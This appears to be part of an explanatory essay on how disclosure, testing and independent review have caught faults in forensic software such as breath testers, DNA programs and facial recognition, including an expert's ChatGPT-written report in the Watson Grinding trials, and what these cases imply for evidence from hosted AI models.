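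The National Law Review explains that jurors must decide from the evidence admitted at trial and the judge's instructions, so they may not consult a chatbot on their own. This rule would apply to a better model too. A judge would have to approve an official AI assistant for jurors, and both sides would want to see its instructions and answers. If a similar model had produced the disputed finding, the assistant might make the same mistake, and jurors could take the matching answer for independent confirmation.

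## Do disclosure, testing and independent review catch errors?

A lawyer can question a witness about a software fault only if someone has already found it. Defendants have had experts search source code for faults, and litigants have demanded experts' chatbot logs. Laboratories have secretly tested their own staff, and states have reviewed old convictions.

Disclosure, testing and independent review have all found errors. They have changed fewer cases than one might expect, often because nobody would pay for the work or could trace the people affected. Most also rely on the software staying the same for years, but the developer of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, can change it at any time.

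### New Jersey's breath test

In New Jersey, a driver whose breath test shows too much alcohol is guilty without further proof, so a fault in the machine can decide the case. Twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest 7110. Michael Patrick King, a retired judge, heard four months of testimony and found the device reliable in February 2007, before the defence had examined its software. The manufacturer, Draeger, then joined the case. In *State v. Chun* (2007), the Supreme Court of New Jersey let the drivers hire an independent software house, at their own expense, to analyse the code and report within 90 days.

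The review found a programming error, described in the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). Police take a third breath sample when the first two readings are too far apart. In those cases, a buffer overflow, in which a program writes data outside the space reserved for it, could make the machine report the wrong final figure. The machine still printed each measurement correctly, so prosecutors could work out the right figure, and the court ordered them to do so for every pending case with three samples. It also ordered Draeger to switch a check for catastrophic errors back on. The review found few other actual errors, and the court upheld the device.

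The challenge was slow, and more than 10,000 drunk-driving cases waited for the result, according to Claims Journal's *New Jersey High Court to Weigh Alcohol Test Reliability* (2013). Five years after the ruling, defence lawyers complained that the state had still not revised the software as ordered. The court again found the test reliable, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

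New Jersey later replaced the machine with a new model, the Alcotest 9510, and nobody has completed a similar review of it. According to the New Jersey Courts' *Notice and Order* (2025), the state's highest court chose Colleen Cunningham's case in May 2023 to test the new model and put many other prosecutions on hold. Cunningham asked the state to pay for her experts, since her case would settle the matter for everyone. The judge running the hearings agreed, but the high court overruled him, and the public defender's office found that she did not qualify for its help. After more than two years of motions, mostly about money, she withdrew her challenge. The court dismissed the case in December 2025 and let the other prosecutions resume.

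That is a bad precedent for AI, because hosted models change far more often than breath-testing machines. If each new version needs its own review and a defendant willing to pay for it, most versions will never be reviewed.

The conditions that the court set in 2008 would transfer better. It required the state to lock the software so that only the manufacturer could alter it, print the version number on every report and give public notice of changes. A court could ask for much the same from a company whose model produces evidence. Reading the code would help less, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers set in training, which nobody can read as instructions. An expert might find a fault in the code that crops a photograph before it goes into a face-recognition model, but would have to run the model to learn how often it confuses lookalikes.

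### Faults in DNA software

New York City's medical examiner wrote its own probabilistic genotyping program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 cases between 2011 and 2016. In *United States v. Johnson*, a federal gun case, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to show the defence the source code. Publicly funded lawyers hired an expert, Nathaniel Adams, who found a function that the laboratory had not disclosed. Under some conditions, this function discarded part of the DNA data before the program calculated the likelihood ratio.

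After a reading of the code revealed the function, the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews and her colleagues ran the program to measure its effect. Their 2019 study found that 104 of 439 samples (24%) triggered the function, which pushed results towards falsely including people whose DNA was not in the sample.

Few cases are known to have changed as a result. In 2020 New York's highest court held that a trial judge should not have admitted an FST result without a Frye hearing, but it upheld the conviction because the other evidence was strong. Nobody knows how many of the 1,350 results would change without the hidden function.

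The developers of STRmix have found faults too. In 2015 authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding error had affected results in 60 criminal cases. The developers publish a list of known faults, which is free to defendants and reaches every laboratory that uses the program. The list depends on the company's honesty, but a laboratory that has kept its data can check a fault's effect by rerunning the data on a corrected version. Police who use a hosted model could likewise keep the original photograph or recording and check the finding on a later model.

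### Trade secrets and protective orders

Companies often refuse to disclose source code because competitors could copy it. The usual response is a protective order, in which the judge lets the defence's experts examine the code but forbids them to share it or use it for anything else.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case that relied on TrueAllele, a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the program's source code. Its maker, Cybergenetics, had offered to let experts read the code on a company computer and take handwritten notes, with liability of $1 million if they leaked it. The company also said that reading all 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour, would take eight and a half years. The court held that a defendant who shows a particular need for the code must be able to examine it under a suitable protective order. It cited the faults in FST and STRmix as evidence that independent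 review can matter.

Cybergenetics rightly points out that testing a program on known samples is usually a quicker way to measure its accuracy. The Third Circuit relied on a similar argument in 2026 when it refused Hunter Anderson's request for TrueAllele's code. But tests find only the errors that their samples trigger. The Alcotest fault appeared only with a third breath, and FST's hidden function affected a minority of samples, so a small set of tests could have missed either one.

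Protective orders can also limit who learns about errors. The order in *Johnson* kept FST's code secret until October 2017, when Caproni lifted it at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. A fault in forensic software can affect hundreds of people, yet an expert bound by such an order may be able to warn only one of them. A better order would keep the code secret but let the expert report any error that could affect other cases.

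In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), another New Jersey appeals court considered a facial recognition search. New York police had named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match" for a man who robbed a shop, and witnesses then picked out his photograph. The court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the program and its error rate, any editing of the image, and the other candidates the search returned.

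Most of that information is not a trade secret, and a lawyer needs it to ask about thresholds, galleries and rival candidates, which are questions a police officer can answer. The same approach would work for a hosted model, since police can save the image, settings and results themselves. They would have to do so when they run the search, because both the officer and the company may be unable to recreate it three years later.

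### The Watson Grinding trials

The wording of a request to a chatbot can reveal more than the chatbot's code, as in the case of a Texas expert whose use of ChatGPT worked against him in court. In January 2020, a propylene leak at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston caused an explosion that killed three people and damaged hundreds of homes. Residents sued 3M, which serviced the factory's gas detectors. 3M hired the expert, an engineer named Josh Autenrieth, for a trial in summer 2026. He earned $90,000 at $475 an hour, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026).

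A lawyer for the residents noticed that one of Autenrieth's documents, a five-page "citation overlay", looked like AI output. The lawyers paused his deposition (questioning under oath before trial) for three hours while he collected 350 pages of ChatGPT conversations. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reports that Autenrieth had asked ChatGPT for "an exceptional expert witness report" that defended 3M's standard of care and showed the company was "0% at fault". In another exchange, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

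ChatGPT produced a draft report for 3M's expert witness 17 minutes after the main request, according to *AI prompts in discovery* (Swift, 2026). The draft described dividing legal fault as a matter for the court, then gave 3M "0% technical causative responsibility". The residents' lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had created more than 80% of the final report, CBS News reports. 3M tried to disqualify its own expert, and the residents' lawyers then called him themselves. He admitted that most of the report came from ChatGPT but stood by his credentials, according to Irish Legal News' *US: Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*.

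The log shows that the expert asked for a conclusion before doing the analysis, which jurors would not have learned from a bare statement that he had used AI. This gives them a reason to discount his report in particular, but it does not prove that 3M was at fault.

The jury found 3M 30% responsible. The log may not explain that finding, because three earlier juries had heard claims about the same explosion before Autenrieth typed his request on 10 June 2026.

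| Verdict | Plaintiffs | Finding about 3M | Award | Jury heard about the ChatGPT log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 5 residents | Liable, along with Teledyne-Detcon | $37.9 million | No |
| November 2025 | 5 residents | 49% responsible | $118.7 million | No |
| May 2026 | 6 business owners | Not responsible | None | No |
| August 2026 | 24 residents | 30% responsible | $61.5 million | Yes |

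The figures for both trials come from the plaintiffs' lawyers. Those for November are from the National Law Review's *Harris County Jury Awards $118.7 Million in Second Watson Grinding Explosion Trial* (2025), and those for August are from a statement by Arnold & Itkin, another of the plaintiffs' law firms, *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026). Reporters gave slightly different totals. Shrake (2025), in *Jury Awards $118M for Victims of Watson Grinding Explosion*, counted seven plaintiffs in November, and Casady (2026), in *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M*, counted 30 in August.

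Comparing the trials is not a sound way to judge the log's effect, because much else differed between them. The May plaintiffs were businesses, and Casady (2026), in *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*, reports that the jury took less than five hours to blame the factory alone. The awards also depend on how badly each plaintiff was hurt. Comparing the last two trials suggests that 3M lost because of the log, but comparing the second and fourth suggests that the log did no harm, since the jury that never heard of it gave 3M a larger share of the blame.

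Other evidence against 3M was strong enough to persuade a jury without the log. *Jury Awards $37.9M to Residents Affected by Houston Watson Grinding Explosion* (Shrake, 2025) reports that, after the first trial, jurors told the plaintiffs' lawyers that a deciding factor was a technician who had charged for work he had not done. In the fourth trial, the plaintiffs argued that the gas sensors could never have raised an alarm because nobody had properly wired them into the factory's control system.

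The August jury also came close to reaching no verdict. Jurors sent the judge four notes saying they were deadlocked 9–3, one vote short of the ten that a twelve-person Texas civil jury needs. One juror changing sides could have been enough for a verdict, and nobody outside the jury room knows whether the log played a part. A mock-jury experiment could measure the log's effect by showing everyone the same trial and only half of them the log. 3M plans to appeal.

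### When nobody kept the prompts

Autenrieth's log came to light because a lawyer recognised AI writing and the conversations still existed. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, a pollution case in Connecticut, the plaintiff's expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, used GPT-4o as a "sieve" to choose which documents to read. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose her team's prompts. This was apparently the first federal order of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026).

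According to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*, the foundation objected that the order required it to produce something that did not exist. In November, Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order and set a deadline of 18 December. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) gives his additional reason, that prompts used to select an expert's documents are part of the basis for her opinions. Federal rules already require experts to disclose that basis. The parties' 2024 agreement on what their experts would hand over did not mention AI, and nobody kept a complete record of the prompts.

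Using AI to filter documents matters even if the expert then reads every document it selects, because neither she nor the other side sees what it left out. The other side could test the filter by running the same prompts and sampling the rejected documents, but only if it has the prompts.

*Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which a California federal court let lawyers withhold prompts from an investigation because they reflected the lawyers' own thinking. The protection is reasonable, since lawyers could not otherwise use AI to prepare a case in private. But it also means a lawyer could put the same question to a chatbot twenty times and pass only the most helpful answer to the expert.

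Swift expects people to learn from the 3M case and stop writing down what they want. They might instead ask a chatbot for five framings and pick one. That is likely, and disclosure will then mainly catch careless people. A judge could make evasion harder by requiring experts to save every prompt and answer, and by letting jurors hear when the record is incomplete.

Of these safeguards, prompt disclosure is the easiest to adapt to a hosted model. A record of the prompts takes little effort to keep and stays useful after the developer replaces the model, but it cannot show whether the model's answer was right.

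### Blind tests in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center runs blind proficiency tests on its analysts. The city set up the independent laboratory after scandals at its police crime laboratory, where bad DNA work helped convict an innocent teenager, Josiah Sutton, of rape. The city pays for the laboratory, including its blind tests.

Over about two and a half years, managers submitted 376 fingerprints in 144 fake cases, and no examiner matched a print to the wrong person. In 51 fake firearms cases between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners reached 570 conclusions, with no wrong identifications or exclusions. That accuracy came partly from caution, because examiners called 40% of the comparisons with a definite right answer inconclusive.

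Even a perfect record in 376 tests is consistent with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 1 in 125. By the odds formula, that record alone would justify a likelihood ratio of about 125, far weaker than most jurors would expect of a fingerprint. The upper limit on the false-positive rate is even higher than 1 in 125, because some of the prints never reached the stage at which an examiner could make a false match.

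The fingerprint tests also showed that when the person who left a print was in the database, the automated search listed that person among its candidates only 41.7% of the time. The tests used realistic prints of mixed quality, and a vendor's benchmark on clean prints would not have predicted that figure.

A police force could test a hosted model in the same way, by sending it photographs of known people through the channel that officers use for real cases. A weekly test would cost little and show when an update had changed the model's results. The force would have to keep the answers from the developer, and replace the photographs regularly in case they ended up in the model's training data. Officers should review the test results as they would real ones, so that the test also measures automation bias. Jurors could then see the results, though they tend to penalise an examiner with a poor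 record more than they reward one with a good record.

### Texas's commission and its reopening law

Laboratories rarely investigate themselves after a mistake. Texas created its Forensic Science Commission in 2005, partly because of the Houston scandal, and pays for it from the state budget. Scientists and lawyers on the commission investigate complaints about forensic work.

One early complaint concerned Cameron Todd Willingham, whom Texas had executed in 2004 for a house fire that killed his three daughters. The commission's review found that fire scientists had since abandoned the beliefs behind the original testimony, but it came too late to change the case. A later complaint concerned Steven Mark Chaney, who was serving a life sentence for murder after a dentist told jurors there was a one in a million chance that someone else had made a bite mark on the victim. In 2016 the commission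 recommended that Texas courts stop using bite-mark comparison until researchers had validated it, and in 2018 the state's highest criminal court declared Chaney innocent.

The commission could not have freed Chaney itself, and its recommendation does not bind judges. His case succeeded partly because of a second reform, a 2013 law that lets prisoners challenge a conviction when new science contradicts the evidence used at trial. The prisoner has to show that the jury would probably not have convicted if it had heard the new science. Legislators passed the law after the courts upheld Neal Robbins's murder conviction even though the medical examiner had withdrawn her finding that the child was killed.

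The law has helped few people. In a 2024 report, the Texas Defender Service, a nonprofit that represents people facing execution, examined 74 applications under the law and found that the court had granted about a fifth, none from death row prisoners. Applicants without a nonprofit's support usually have to find their own scientists.

For AI evidence, the commission could examine how police use a hosted model and recommend limits, but it has little power over the company that makes the model. The reopening law might work better. If a later, better-tested model excluded a prisoner whom an earlier model had matched to an image, the result could count as new science, provided the police had kept the image. Courts would need some limit on reopening cases, because a new model comes out every few months and will sometimes wrongly give a different result.

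### Mass dismissals in Massachusetts and New Jersey

Individual appeals cannot correct a fault that affects thousands of cases. In Massachusetts, the drug-laboratory chemist Annie Dookhan reported results for samples that she had not tested. After her arrest in 2012, public defenders and civil-liberties lawyers spent years making this argument. In January 2017 the state's highest court told prosecutors to list the convictions they could still prove without her work and drop the rest. That April they dropped 21,587 cases. They later dropped thousands more because another chemist, Sonja Farak, had been taking drugs from her laboratory. The state later agreed to pay up to $14 million to refund fines and fees.

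Many of the defendants probably did have drugs, so the dismissals do not measure how many results were wrong. The dismissals show what happens when the side that produced the unreliable evidence has to decide which cases can proceed without it.

New Jersey put more of the burden on defendants. A police sergeant, Marc Dennis, had certified calibration checks of Alcotest machines without performing them properly, which put more than 20,000 results in doubt. Eileen Cassidy had pleaded guilty based solely on one such result, according to a summary of the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *New Jersey v. Cassidy* (2018). The court threw out her conviction and barred the affected results, but other defendants had to learn that their results were affected and then ask for relief. The court noted in 2025 that it had made the state pay for the defence experts in Cassidy's case.

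Many of those affected were never told. In the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024), a driver facing a heavier sentence as a repeat offender asked whether his 2012 conviction had relied on one of Dennis's machines. Prosecutors argued that it could not have, because it came from an unaffected county and he had received no notice. A retired judge then found, in a 370-page report, that the state had not identified everyone affected or fully notified those it should have. The court ordered prosecutors to check the records, by machine serial number, whenever a repeat offender's earlier conviction dates from the relevant years. A defendant who wants to undo that conviction still has to file a separate challenge.

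New Jersey could slowly correct its mistake because it had a spreadsheet of 236,664 breath tests that linked each driver to a machine. Most police forces keep no such list for face searches or chatbot analyses, especially where officers use the result as a lead and never mention it in court. A fault in a hosted model could affect every case that relied on that version, across many states. Finding the defendants would require a register of the model, version and date used in each investigation, which officers would have to start filling in before anyone knew of a fault.
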